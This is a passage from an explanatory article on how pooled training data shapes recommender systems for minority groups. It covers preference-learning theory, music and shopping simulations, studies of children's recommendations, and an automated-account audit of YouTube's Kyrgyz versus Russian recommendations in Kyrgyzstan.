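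So pooled data can also cause a recommender to show a minority user too much of her own group's content, the opposite of the effect of shrinkage on a new B user. An audit that checks only whether minority users see enough minority content would miss this.

Longer user vectors did not help in Guo and colleagues' simulations, at least up to 128 numbers per user. Suitable vectors mostly existed with 64 numbers, but the standard training method did not find them. Giving each user several vectors, and scoring each item by the one that suits it best, does work in theory. Guo and colleagues proved that if a user has at least as many vectors as there are places on the recommendation list, any combination of individually reachable items can appear.

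Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, calculated how many numbers each vector needs for a search engine to be able to return every possible set of documents with a clear gap in score between that set and the rest. With a million documents, each vector needs at least 52 numbers for sets of ten and at least 425 for sets of a hundred. The same geometry applies when a user's vector replaces the search query's. But a feed does not need to produce every possible combination, so we cannot tell from these figures whether it can produce the ones a particular minority wants.

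### Learning from comparisons

Some systems learn from choices between two options. Developers of chatbots, for example, ask people which of two answers is better. The usual method gives each option a score u and assumes that people choose a over b with probability

P(a over b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

Training then finds the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. Each option gets one score, so the model cannot represent differences in what people want. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input, such as who is choosing.

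With hidden context, the method provably ranks options by Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An option's Borda count is the average probability that it wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair and a model that can assign any score to any option. The best-fitting scores must reproduce each option's average rate of winning, because otherwise moving a score up or down would improve the fit. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted rate of winning, the scores put the options in the same order as their Borda counts.

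With two options, this is majority rule. If every A user chooses X and every B user chooses Y, X wins with 90 per cent, however strongly B users prefer Y. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for university applicants, most of whom come from wealthy families and would rather not read about grants for poorer students. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which saves most users a little time but deprives a few of the information they most need.

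With more than two options, the result can also go against the majority. Suppose option a is worth 10 to 60 per cent of people and nothing to the rest, option b is worth 3 to 90 per cent and 1 to the rest, and option c is worth 2 to everyone. Option a has by far the highest average value, and 60 per cent of people prefer it to b and to c. But b wins 90 per cent of its comparisons with c and 40 per cent with a. Its average is therefore 65 per cent, against 60 per cent for a, and the model ranks b first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of the Borda rule, which may not rank an option first even if a majority prefers it to each of the others.

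No algorithm could always recover an option's average value from pooled choices alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues show this with two imaginary populations. In both, option a is worth 0 to everyone. In the first, option b is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, an average of 1. In the second, it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, an average of −1. Both populations split evenly between a and b, so their recorded choices are identical, even though b is better on average only in the first.

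This theory came out of chatbot training and applies to recommenders only by analogy. A recommender's input usually includes the user's own history, so much of the context is not hidden. Most recommenders also predict reactions to single items, and according to Siththaranjan and colleagues, a model that fits numerical ratings by least squares does learn the average value. The analogy is closest when a platform trains one model on many people's comparisons, with no information about who made them, and applies it to everyone.

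### When pooling helps the smaller group

A group-specific model would avoid many of these errors, but it needs enough data from the group. A rate estimated from n reactions by B's members to Y posts has an expected squared error of 0.6 × 0.4 / n. The pooled rate of 0.33 is off by 0.27, a squared error of 0.073, so it is the better guess until the group has supplied four reactions. The threshold is this low because the groups in the example differ so much. If B's true rate were 0.4, the pooled rate would be 0.31 and would remain the better guess until there were 30 reactions. A popular video collects 30 reactions from a large minority within minutes, but a new post in a small language may never get that many.

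People also belong to several groups at once. Ten overlapping groups can form 1,024 combinations, and a separate model for each would have little data to learn from. Ling and Ziani compared such models with methods that share data between overlapping groups. In a simulation based on Goodreads book clubs, each reader's tastes were the average of their clubs' tastes, and the best sharing method did better than separate models. In another, based on ratings from the site BoardGameGeek, people who liked a particular combination of themes could have different tastes from fans of each theme, and separate models did better. Pooling therefore helps people in a small combination of groups only if their tastes resemble those of the larger groups they belong to.

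The majority's presence can also change how fast a system learns about the minority. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (2018) proves this for a standard learning algorithm that chooses between routes. In one version of the problem, the minority's total loss stays bounded if the algorithm serves only the minority, but keeps growing if it serves everyone. Changing which route is better reverses the result.

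Collaborative filtering can do much better than simple shrinkage because it compares a user with similar people as well as with the average. Suppose the system has learned that there are two kinds of user. A B user is twice as likely as an A user to engage with a Y post (0.6 against 0.3) and 1.8 times as likely to skip an X post (0.9 against 0.5). If a newcomer does both, the odds that she is a B user rise from 1:9 to 3.6:9, or 2:5. Her predicted engagement rates for X and Y posts are then equal, at 0.386, and one more Y engagement or X skip puts Y first. Simple shrinkage needed six posts of each type. This faster adjustment depends on pooled data, because the system learned what B users are like from other B users.

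Most of the remaining gap closes once the system has a long history for a user. After 100 posts of each type, even simple shrinkage puts Y far ahead, and heavy users of a video app watch that many in a day or two. The disadvantage remains for new and occasional users, for subjects that rarely come up, and for items the system never tries. Recommendations also take longer to improve for small groups, because their members make fewer visits in total. Ling and Ziani proved that in the worst case, a group's average loss per visit can shrink no faster than one over the square root of the number of visits its members have made.

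### When a group's clicks conflict with its values

More data helps only if the group's engagement reflects what its members want. Suppose Y posts ridicule B's religion, and B's members engage with 60 per cent of them by replying in protest, while X posts merely bore them. As the records build up, the estimate for Y climbs from 0.33 towards 0.6, and the statistical confidence in ranking Y first increases. A model trained only on group B's data would show Y from the first day, whereas the pooled model at least starts with X.

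The four measures of unequal error would not reveal the problem either, and would improve as the predictions for group B became more accurate. Yao and Huang acknowledge that their measures assume people rate items according to their true preferences, and that correcting for other influences may require information from outside the ratings. For a feed, that could mean surveying users, whose answers often differ from their engagement. The company would then have to change its ranking objective, since the system is already working as designed under the old one.

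## Simulations on listening and shopping records

The groups in these examples are imaginary. To test whether the same effects appear in real data, researchers train standard algorithms on logs of what people played, watched or bought, then compare the recommendations with each group's own history. Users don't see the recommendations, so the experiments cost little to run, and anyone with the same logs can repeat them.

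Most of these studies measure calibration, which is how closely recommendations match the proportions in a user's own history. If a fifth of the songs a Finnish listener plays are Finnish, about a fifth of calibrated recommendations will be Finnish. Some studies also train a model on one group's data alone for comparison, which helps show whether pooling data across groups caused a mismatch.

### A hundred rounds of music recommendations

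In *Oh, Behave! Country Representation Dynamics Created by Feedback Loops*, Lesota, Geiger and colleagues (2024) used records from Last.fm, a website that logs the music its users play. Their sample covered 11,776 users and about 100,000 tracks from 2018 and 2019. They took each track's country from MusicBrainz, an open encyclopedia of music.

American artists accounted for 45 per cent of the listening in the sample, but American users did only 14 per cent of it. A model that learns from these records to favour American music therefore learns mostly from Brazilians, Germans, Russians and other non-Americans.

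In each round of the simulation, an algorithm trained on three-quarters of the records and recommended ten new tracks to every user. The simulated user then played one of the ten, choosing the track at rank r with probability

P(r) = e^(−0.1r) / Σⱼ e^(−0.1j), with j running from 1 to 10

The first track had a 15 per cent chance of being chosen and the tenth a 6 per cent chance. The chosen track was added to the user's history, and the algorithm was retrained on the enlarged records. After 100 rounds, simulated choices made up about one-third of the profile of a user who started with the average history of 194 tracks.

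Lesota and colleagues ran the simulation separately for six algorithms. Pop recommends the most popular tracks. ItemKNN recommends tracks that share listeners with the tracks a user has already played. BPR is a form of matrix factorization, and NeuMF combines matrix factorization with a neural network. MultiVAE compresses each user's history into a short list of numbers and uses it to predict the missing tracks. LightGCN adjusts the vector of each user and track towards those of its neighbours in the network linking users to the tracks they played.

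| Algorithm | Local share of recommendations | US share of recommendations | Local share of profiles | Divergence of profiles | Accuracy at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop | −47.5% | +15.6% | −22.5% | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| ItemKNN | +0.4% | +4.8% | +2.1% | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| BPR | −6.6% | +3.5% | −7.0% | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| NeuMF | −39.7% | +17.0% | −19.5% | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| MultiVAE | −21.2% | +7.5% | −10.5% | 0.09 | 0.12 |
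| LightGCN | −3.5% | +0.5% | −3.6% | 0.08 | 0.14 |

The percentages compare the last round with users' original profiles, in which 18 per cent of the music was local. NeuMF's −39.7 per cent therefore means about 11 per cent of its final recommendations were local. LightGCN's changes were small enough to be due to chance.

NeuMF was also the least accurate of the five personalised algorithms, so a company choosing by accuracy would have rejected it. MultiVAE is more worrying because it was nearly as accurate as BPR but cut the local share of recommendations three times as much.

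### Stable averages, changed profiles

The divergence column shows how much individual profiles changed. Lesota and colleagues sorted each user's music into local, American and other, and compared the shares before and after the simulation using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ Σ H(c) log₂[H(c) / M(c)] + ½ Σ H*(c) log₂[H*(c) / M(c)]

H(c) is the original share of category c, H*(c) is the final share, and M(c) is the average of the two. The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two profiles have no category in common.

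For example, a Finnish listener's music might shift from 40 per cent Finnish, 40 per cent American and 20 per cent other to 20, 60 and 20 per cent. The average of the two mixes is 30, 50 and 20 per cent. Comparing the original mix with this average gives 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.3) + 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.5) = 0.037, and comparing the new mix with it gives 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.3) + 0.6 log₂(0.6/0.5) = 0.041. The divergence is the mean of the two sums, 0.039.

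If a second Finn's profile changes in exactly the opposite way, her divergence is also 0.039, and the average Finnish share for the two stays at 30 per cent. ItemKNN produced a similar pattern across many users. It barely changed the average local share but distorted individual profiles more than any other personalised algorithm. Its average divergence was 0.12, which is what the first Finn's would have been if her Finnish share had dropped from 40 to 8 per cent and her American share had risen by the same amount. Users with short histories probably account for much of that average, since everyone received 100 new tracks however few they started with.

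ItemKNN was also the most accurate algorithm and the best at matching users' taste for popular or obscure music. A company that checked those two measures and the average local share would have found little wrong with it.

The effects also varied by country. NeuMF cut the local share of profiles by 66.5 per cent for Japanese users, of whom there were only 101, and by 56.6 per cent for Italians, but by 3.3 per cent for Americans. Most algorithms distorted the profiles of Finns, Poles, Russians, Japanese and Italians the most. A country's small share of the data explains some of this. Finland and Brazil had almost the same number of tracks in the sample, but Brazil had 1,064 users to Finland's 420, and Brazilians' profiles changed less. However, Polish and Russian profiles were among the most distorted even though each country had over a thousand users. Dutch, Canadian, Australian and Norwegian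 users were among the least affected despite their countries' small catalogues, possibly because they already played a lot of American music and little from their own countries.

Except under NeuMF and Pop, American music's share rose significantly in only a few countries, while local music's share fell in more. Lesota and colleagues infer that the lost share went to music from many other countries because local music's share was small to begin with.

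### The same question on Deezer

Last.fm's users are not typical listeners. Matrosova, Louail and colleagues (2024), in *Do Recommender Systems Promote Local Music?*, obtained a month of records from the streaming service Deezer, covering 10,000 users each in France, Germany and Brazil. They used them to repeat an earlier experiment that Lesota and others had published in 2022, which had no feedback loop. For ItemKNN and NeuMF, they calculated the bias towards local music:

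Bias = (1/M) Σᵤ [L_rec(u) − L(u)]

M is the number of users, L(u) is the local share of what user u played, and L_rec(u) is the local share of what the algorithm recommended to her. If one user plays 30 per cent local music and four of her ten recommended tracks are local, her difference is +0.1. If another plays 60 per cent and gets three out of ten, his is −0.3. The bias averages these differences, so opposite errors can cancel out here too. For these two users it is −0.1, or ten percentage points too little local music.

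With models trained on all countries together and lists of ten tracks, NeuMF had a negative bias on the Last.fm data in all three countries, meaning it recommended less local music than people played. On the Deezer data, both algorithms had a positive bias in all three.

Deezer and Last.fm users listen to very different music. Local music made up 2.5 times as large a share of Brazilians' listening on Deezer as on Last.fm. French users' ten most-played tracks on Last.fm included songs by Portishead and Radiohead, and only one artist with a French label. Their top ten on Deezer included seven artists with a French label, most of them rappers. Last.fm attracts enthusiasts who like to organise their music collections, and most of them speak English, so a result about its French users may not apply to French listeners in general.

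Matrosova and colleagues also trained models on each country separately. If other countries' listeners were drawing recommendations away from local music, this should have raised the local share. It did for NeuMF in Germany on the Last.fm data, where the bias turned positive, but ItemKNN's bias in Brazil turned negative. The direction of the bias could also depend on the length of the list. In one case, NeuMF had a negative bias with up to 45 recommendations and a positive one with 50 or more. When the researchers trained the French NeuMF model 20 times on Last.fm data, with different random starting points and data splits, some runs favoured local music and others did not.

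Deciding which music is local was just as difficult. Matrosova and colleagues compared MusicBrainz with two sets of labels from Deezer, one for the country where an artist is mainly active and one for the country of origin. French artists made up 50 per cent of French users' labelled listening using the activity labels, and 34 per cent using the origin labels. For German Deezer users, NeuMF had a negative bias with the activity labels and a positive bias with the origin labels. No set of labels covered more than 41 per cent of what Brazilians played. Some labels also look wrong, such as the one marking the Norwegian band a-ha as Dutch in the list of French users' favourites.

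These results count against the general claim that pooled training erases local culture. NeuMF reduces local music on Last.fm records, but it can increase it for a different set of listeners. The results also weaken the case for group-specific models as a remedy, since a company that trained a separate model for each country could not be sure of the direction or size of the effect.

The Deezer experiment was a mild test of pooling, however, because each country supplied a third of the users and none of the users were in the United States. Recommendations might be much worse for a country that supplied only one per cent of the records. Recommending more local music is also not always an improvement. A Brazilian who mostly plays jazz may not want more Brazilian pop just because it suits a typical Brazilian listener.

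### Children in a system trained mostly on adults

Children are a real minority in many datasets. In *The Impact of Mainstream-Driven Algorithms on Recommendations for Children*, Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025) compared training algorithms on data from 18,065 Last.fm listeners of all ages with training them on data from only the 1,215 who were 16 or younger. They trained the algorithms on listening from June to August 2013 and tested them on what people played in October. The algorithms included iALS, a matrix factorization method, and RP3β, which follows links from a user's songs to other people who played them, and then to those people's other songs.

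| Algorithm | Training data | Accuracy for children | Genre divergence for children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular | Everyone | 0.0061 | 0.1001 |
| Most popular | Children only | 0.0112 | 0.1084 |
| RP3β | Everyone | 0.0146 | 0.0596 |
| RP3β | Children only | 0.0026 | 0.0745 |
| iALS | Everyone | 0.0269 | 0.0685 |
| iALS | Children only | 0.0270 | 0.0646 |

Genre divergence is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the genres a child had played and those the algorithm recommended, so a lower value means a closer match. Training on children alone slightly improved iALS's match with their genres and left its accuracy unchanged. The same change cut RP3β's accuracy by more than 80 per cent. It made the popularity list more accurate, because fewer than half of the 50 most popular songs overall were also among children's top 50.

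The pooled models already served children reasonably well. iALS was more accurate for them (0.0269) than for listeners aged 17 to 29 (0.0185), who supplied most of the data. Ungruh and colleagues suggest this is because children tend to like songs that are popular with everyone. The two age groups' average genre mixes also differed by only 0.0041, far less than the gap between a typical child's listening history and recommendations, so pooling could do little harm of this kind.

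The child-only models were trained on different people and on a fifteenth as many, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of these two changes. A third set of models, trained on 1,215 listeners of all ages, would have shown how much of RP3β's decline was due to having less data. The separate national models in the Deezer study also had fewer records than the pooled one.

The result for music did not carry over to other media. In *Impacts of Mainstream-Driven Algorithms on Recommendations for Children Across Domains*, Ungruh, Bellogín and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with films, books and a new set of music records. Children were between 4 and 8 per cent of users in each dataset. They concluded that standard recommenders again worked well for children's music but failed to capture their preferences in films and books. Even so, most of the algorithms needed adults' data to make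 suitable recommendations for children, so a minority that is poorly served by a pooled model can still do worse without it.

### Shoppers in different countries

Online shops have a commercial reason to study the same problem, since a company that opens in a new country has few records there and many at home. In an example from *Cross-Market Product Recommendation* (Bonab, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2021), a shop learns from Americans to recommend iPhones and then recommends them in Germany, where people prefer Samsung phones. To study such cases, Bonab and colleagues collected 52.5 million records of shoppers' reviews and ratings from 18 national Amazon sites.

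The researchers added American data to the electronics records of seven smaller markets: Germany, Japan, India, France, Canada, Mexico and Britain. With this data, NeuMF, the personalised algorithm that had cut local music most on Last.fm, predicted purchases better in all seven. A simpler form of matrix factorization improved in Germany, Japan and India but got worse in the other four. For both algorithms, the researchers drew equal numbers of records from the American and local markets, which worked better than merging all the data and kept Americans from outnumbering local shoppers.

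Data from the largest market, the United States, did not always help most. It raised NeuMF's accuracy score for Japan from 0.339 to 0.345, while data from the best of the other markets raised it to 0.389. Proximity was also a poor guide. Canada and Mexico share the most products with the United States, but the three countries' purchasing patterns had little in common. The patterns of Germany, France and Britain were the most alike. *Data Optimisation for a Deep Learning Recommender System* (2021) tested whether such similarities predict which data will help. Data from a similar market worked better than data from a dissimilar one in two comparisons and slightly worse in a third.

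Bonab and colleagues built the Amazon collection by starting from products that were popular in the United States and looking for the same products elsewhere. A rice cooker sold only in Japan, for example, is not in the data, so no experiment with this collection can detect whether American records keep such products from being recommended.

More recent work shows that pooling can also harm the largest group. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Transfer to Collaboration*, took eight of the markets and trained the same algorithm first on each market's own records and then on all of them together. The table gives the percentage of shoppers whose next product was among the algorithm's top ten recommendations, for seven of the markets:

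| Market | Shoppers | Own data | Pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 35,916 | 16.4 | 14.5 |
| Canada | 5,675 | 17.8 | 18.1 |
| Britain | 4,847 | 27.0 | 31.0 |
| France | 2,396 | 28.3 | 27.8 |
| Germany | 2,373 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| Japan | 487 | 29.0 | 26.7 |
| India | 239 | 44.4 | 44.8 |

Americans supplied 68 per cent of the records but got worse recommendations from the pooled model. Britons gained the most. The figures for the smallest markets are based on very few people. Japan's decline amounts to 11 shoppers and India's gain to one shopper.

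Chen and colleagues use the term negative transfer for the harm that another market's data does to a target market, and source degradation for the harm to the market that supplies the data. Their method tries to avoid both by sharing only part of what each market learns. For example, people in many countries buy a charger after a phone, but the popular brands differ. Standard training treats the exact product someone bought as the only right answer, so it teaches the model local brands along with the general habit. Chen and colleagues instead gave partial credit for products with similar descriptions. Each market trained its own copy this way, and the company averaged the copies, giving every market equal weight. Each market then adjusted the shared model to its own products.

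This method did better than training on local data alone in almost every market, and removing the shared stage lowered the hit rate in all eight. These results suggest that a system can learn general habits from everyone and specific preferences from the group it serves, so designers have more options than a pooled model or a group-specific one.

*Cross-Country Code-Mixing for Generative Recommendation* (2026) mixes the data itself, replacing products in one country's shopping histories with comparable ones from another. That requires deciding what counts as a valid substitute. Matching products by their descriptions and shopping patterns may work for phone chargers but could fail for food, clothing or religious goods, where buyers may see two similar products as very different.

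### Correcting the recommendations directly

Other researchers leave the training data pooled and change the model or its output. In *Provider Fairness Across Continents in Collaborative Recommender Systems*, Gómez, Boratto and Salamó (2022) studied films and books grouped by continent of production. In their film data, over 60 per cent of the films came from the United States, and these received about 70 per cent of the ratings. The algorithms favoured the best-represented continents beyond their share of the data, and the less represented a continent was, the larger its shortfall.

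An earlier correction by the same researchers had only stopped the main producing country from getting more than its share. This left large differences among the others, because the freed places in the lists did not go to them evenly. The new method reorders the lists until each continent's share of recommendations matches its share of the data, with little loss of accuracy. The researchers did not attempt this for individual countries because, with over 60 countries and short lists, they expected the recommendations to become much less accurate.

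*Embedding Cultural Diversity in Prototype-based Recommender Systems* (Moradi, Neophytou and colleagues, 2024) modifies a model that describes each user and item by its similarity to a set of typical examples. The modified model spreads these examples more evenly, so that fewer cluster around popular items, and describes each user or item using only the nearest examples. Across four datasets, the average rank of the least popular items improved by 27 per cent, but that of items from under-represented countries improved by only 2 per cent. As with ItemKNN, reducing the bias towards popular items did little to correct the bias between countries.

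### Nationality as a stand-in for values

A song's country label is a poor guide to its values. Lesota and colleagues point out that MusicBrainz labels refer to the area an artist is mainly associated with, which may not reflect a song's language or how well it represents a culture. David Guetta's "Say My Name" is labeled French, although its lyrics are in English. A Brazilian evangelical may find more of her values in an American gospel song than in a Brazilian carnival hit, but the gospel song would count as a loss under every measure of local music.

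Genres and product categories have the same weakness. *Mirror, Mirror* comes closer to values by looking for stereotypes of gender, race and religion in film and book recommendations that might reach children. Every algorithm it tested recommended stereotypical items frequently, and gender stereotypes were especially common. But the study checks whether items have a feature the researchers consider harmful, and does not compare the items with what the children or their parents value.

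All the calibration studies also treat past behaviour as the standard, although people may have settled for what was available. Earlier recommendations may also have shaped their histories. Matrosova and colleagues could not tell how much this affected their results, because their Deezer records combine music people chose themselves with music the service recommended.

### Simulated and real listeners

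Lesota and colleagues' simulated users never look for music themselves and play one recommended track per round. Real people vary much more, and Matrosova and colleagues cite research showing that only a minority of streaming users rely mainly on algorithmic recommendations. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), simulated users follow the recommender with a set probability and otherwise choose for themselves. If a quarter of new listening came from NeuMF's final recommendations and the rest kept its usual 18 per cent local share, about 16 per cent of new listening would be local, compared with 11 per cent if people played only recommendations. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) warns that modelling choices like these strongly affect the results.

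In *From Previous Plays to Long-Term Tastes* (2025), Ungruh and colleagues fitted a model of choice to six months of behaviour from each of 1,262 Last.fm users, who were between 12 and 25 at the start. In the model, users were more likely to pick genres they had played often or recently. The researchers then simulated four more years of listening and compared the results with what the same people had actually played.

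The real listeners gradually moved away from their early tastes, and younger ones moved further. Many 13-year-olds changed almost immediately. The simulated listeners drifted too, but age made no overall difference. Changing tastes are a problem for any study that measures a recommender's effect by comparing a group's final profile with its original one, because such a study assumes that the group's tastes would otherwise have stayed the same.

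## Audits of YouTube and TikTok with simulated users

Researchers can use logs of listening and shopping to test algorithms they can run themselves. But YouTube and TikTok keep their systems and most of their records private, so outsiders have to study what the platforms show people. One way is to create simulated users, which are automated accounts that behave like a chosen kind of person, and record what the platform recommends to them. Researchers often call these accounts sock puppets and the study an audit. Unlike the simulated listeners in the Last.fm study, which existed only inside a program, these accounts visit the real site.

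### How a simulated user works

A simulated user is a program that controls a web browser. It can scroll, search and play videos, and it records everything the site recommends. *Empire Amplifier* (Escher, Yrysov and colleagues, 2026) used such programs to test whether YouTube steers children in Kyrgyzstan towards Russian. Each one opened a clean Firefox browser on a computer in Kyrgyzstan, with Kyrgyz as the preferred language. The researchers used each simulated user only once, so that its history could not affect the next test.

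A new simulated user has no history, so researchers have to give it one. Escher and colleagues did this through viewing rather than by stating an age in the account settings, which an earlier audit had found made no significant difference to YouTube's recommendations. A simulated Kyrgyz-speaking child watched ten Kyrgyz-language children's videos in random order, for up to about five minutes each, and a simulated Russian-speaking child watched ten in Russian. YouTube can track a browser's viewing through cookies even if nobody logs in.

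The main advantage of this method is that researchers can vary only a simulated user's location, or only its viewing history, whereas two real children differ in many ways. Researchers also don't have to monitor real children. The drawback is that, after the ten videos, these programs chose among the recommendations at random, while a real child chooses what interests them. The results therefore show what YouTube offers someone with a certain viewing history, but not what a child with that history would end up watching.

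### Fifteen families in Bishkek

Kyrgyzstan was under Russian control for about a century until 1991, and Russian is still an official language. Before the audit, the researchers spent about eight months with 15 ethnic Kyrgyz families in Bishkek, the capital. The families had 46 children, aged from nine months to 16 years. The researchers observed meals, homework and screen time, and made over 100 hours of recordings.

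Adults in these families often mixed Kyrgyz and Russian, but many of the children spoke only Russian, even when someone addressed them in Kyrgyz. Their elders thought this affected much more than vocabulary. One woman described a neighbour whose children had all moved to the United States. When he died, they did not read the Quran at his grave and could not divide the horse properly at the funeral dinner. "In their souls they weren't Kyrgyz," she said. People who think this way see a cartoon's language as a matter of values, even when the story is harmless.

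Caregivers and teachers named YouTube as one of the main causes. Of the 74 videos that the researchers saw children watch, 70 were in Russian, one was in English and three had only instrumental music. Children sang and quoted lines from the videos, and toddlers who could not yet talk helped to choose the next one by pointing. A government employee said that her granddaughter, who lived in a village, could name her colours in English and Russian but not in Kyrgyz. One mother paid her internet bill a day late every month so that the house would have a day without YouTube, according to WIRED's *This Indigenous Language Survived Russian Occupation. Can It Survive YouTube?*

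There were other possible causes. Adults in Bishkek largely believe that children need Russian to succeed, and some middle-class parents speak mostly Russian at home. The children themselves preferred Russian, and some were ashamed of how they spoke Kyrgyz. The researchers could not tell from watching families whether YouTube was promoting Russian videos or the children were seeking them out. They therefore designed three experiments based on how these children found videos: on the homepage, by searching and by following recommendations.

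### New users in a city and a village

In the first experiment, 232 simulated users in Bishkek and 232 in the village of Kochkor opened YouTube for the first time and recorded the top six videos on the homepage. About 23 per cent of people in Bishkek are native Russian speakers, compared with 0.06 per cent in the region around Kochkor. If YouTube matched its recommendations to the local language, the homepage in Kochkor would be mostly in Kyrgyz.

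Students at a university in Bishkek then watched the 10,741 different videos from the three experiments and marked each one as containing Kyrgyz, Russian, English, another language or no language at all. A video could have several labels. Software was little help because no public model could transcribe spoken Kyrgyz, and titles can be misleading because YouTube translates some of them automatically. Two students judged each video independently, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement was high, at 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Most of the disputes that the researchers checked were borderline cases, such as a Tom and Jerry cartoon whose only English was on the title card.

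Escher and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 60 per cent of videos are in Russian and 24 per cent are in Kyrgyz, the odds are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 for Russian and 0.24 / 0.76 = 0.316 for Kyrgyz. The odds ratio is 1.5 / 0.316, or about 4.75, even though Russian videos are only two and a half times as common. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference.

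For new users in Bishkek, Russian and Kyrgyz recommendations were about equally common, with an odds ratio of Russian to Kyrgyz of 0.998. In the village of Kochkor, the ratio was 1.15 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.00 to 1.32). If 35 per cent of recommendations there were in Kyrgyz, for example, about 38 per cent would be in Russian. This difference was not quite statistically significant, and neither language's share differed significantly between Bishkek and Kochkor.

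YouTube evidently did not adapt the homepage to a village where hardly anyone is a native Russian speaker, possibly because it lacked the users' exact location. An IP address often identifies a country reliably but not a village, so YouTube may have treated both groups as people in Kyrgyzstan.

The homepage also cannot explain why 95 per cent of the videos the children watched were in Russian. If YouTube contributes to that, it must do so mostly after the first visit.

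### Searching for mermaids and Minecraft

For the second experiment, the researchers used Google's records of popular YouTube searches in Kyrgyzstan as of May 2023. They took 59 terms from the category for children's interests and 85 that appeared only in the general category, which they treated as adults' searches. During the fieldwork, they had observed 35 of the 59 children's terms or found them in device histories. The simulated users searched for each term as people had typed it and in Russian and Kyrgyz translations, and recorded the top ten results.

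The children's search terms, entered as typed, returned mostly Russian videos, while the adults' returned a mixture that included many in Kazakh and Uzbek. This was mainly because about 71 per cent of the children's terms were in Russian, compared with 31 per cent of the adults'. Words that exist only in Russian or only in Kyrgyz returned mostly videos in that language, so a child who types the Kyrgyz word for "mermaid" instead of the Russian one will probably get more Kyrgyz results.

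Even with equal numbers of searches in Russian and Kyrgyz, children's topics returned more Russian than adults' topics did (an odds ratio of 1.51) and much less Kyrgyz (0.12). But the children's list includes "Russian fairy tales", "Baba Yaga" and several searches for *Masha and the Bear*, a Russian cartoon, while the adults' list includes "Kyrgyz film", "songs in Kyrgyz" and the names of Central Asian performers. The best matches for "Russian fairy tales" may be in Russian even when the search is typed in Kyrgyz, and someone who searches for Kyrgyz films in Russian presumably wants films in Kyrgyz. The gap therefore partly reflects what children in Kyrgyzstan already like.

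Words with the same spelling in both languages provide a better test, because the search term does not show which language the user wants. Searches for the 52 such words, including "Minecraft", "TikTok" and "Harry Potter", returned far more Russian than Kyrgyz results. The odds ratio was 4.81, close to the gap between 60 and 24 per cent in the example above. The browser's language preference was set to Kyrgyz throughout, but YouTube apparently gave this little weight.

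Typing habits add to the problem. The Kyrgyz alphabet has three letters that Russian lacks, and on a phone, people have to hold down a key to type them. Many use the closest Russian letter instead, typing "кок" for "көк" ("blue"). Escher and colleagues tested 25 terms with both spellings. On average, the top ten results for the shortcut spelling had about one more Russian video and about one fewer Kyrgyz video.

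### After ten Kyrgyz children's videos

The third experiment tested whether YouTube adapts its recommendations to what a child watches. Simulated users first watched ten videos for children or for adults, in Kyrgyz or Russian. They then took eight steps through the site, following a recommendation or returning to the homepage each time, and recorded the top six recommendations at every step. The researchers analysed between 41 and 47 runs of each kind.

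For three of the four kinds of simulated user, the most common language among the recommended videos was the one they had already watched. After Russian children's videos, Russian was the most common language at all eight steps. After videos for adults, the most common language also matched what the user had watched, whether Kyrgyz or Russian.

The Kyrgyz-speaking child's recommendations were mostly in Kyrgyz at first, but by the eighth step English videos were more common than Kyrgyz ones (an odds ratio of 1.75), as were videos without words (1.60). In another set of runs, the odds of a Kyrgyz recommendation fell by two-thirds between the first step and the last, equivalent to a drop in probability from 50 to 25 per cent.

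Escher and colleagues conclude that children get more Russian than Kyrgyz content even after they show a strong preference for Kyrgyz. Their results from searching support this better than their results from browsing, where they report that English and wordless videos overtook Kyrgyz but do not report that Russian did. They also stress that the simulated children got fewer Kyrgyz recommendations than new users. That comparison is uneven because the new users' recommendations all came from the homepage, while the children's also came from the list beside each video.

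YouTube sustained a Kyrgyz feed for adults but not for children, so the problem is not a general failure to recognise the language. Perhaps few children in YouTube's records watch one Kyrgyz video after another. Collaborative filtering would then have little data on this kind of viewing and would instead recommend what young children around the world watch, much of which is in English or has no words.

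### What families can do about it

Most of the families' own attempts to change how much or what their children watched had failed. Adults hid phones and remote controls on top of refrigerators and wardrobes, but many parents could not enforce limits because they worked long hours or had gone abroad to work. One family blocked popular Russian bloggers, hoping YouTube would suggest Kyrgyz videos instead, but the children ended up watching almost entirely in English.

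Simulated children who shared a device with a Kyrgyz-speaking adult got more Kyrgyz recommendations than those with their own devices, even if the child's own videos were in Russian. The simulated adult watched ten Kyrgyz videos, and after a five-minute pause the child watched ten videos on the same device. When both watched Kyrgyz videos, Kyrgyz recommendations outnumbered Russian and English ones at all eight steps.

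The benefit may be smaller in practice. Many of the videos that YouTube recommended most often on these shared devices were Kyrgyz-language films. Escher and colleagues point out that both children and adults search for films, but a four-year-old who wants cartoons might ignore them, and each Russian cartoon she chose instead would become part of the history. The simulation covered only eight steps after the handover, so it cannot show how long the adult's influence would last.

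The search experiment suggests the simpler habits of translating a child's request into Kyrgyz before typing it and using the full Kyrgyz alphabet. The researchers also recommend sharing playlists of Kyrgyz videos, which would bypass the recommendations, though they did not test this. All of these measures require work from families. A language filter would be easier for them, and WIRED reported that the researchers were trying to meet with YouTube to discuss one. YouTube did not respond to WIRED's requests for comment.

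### Why the results lean towards Russian

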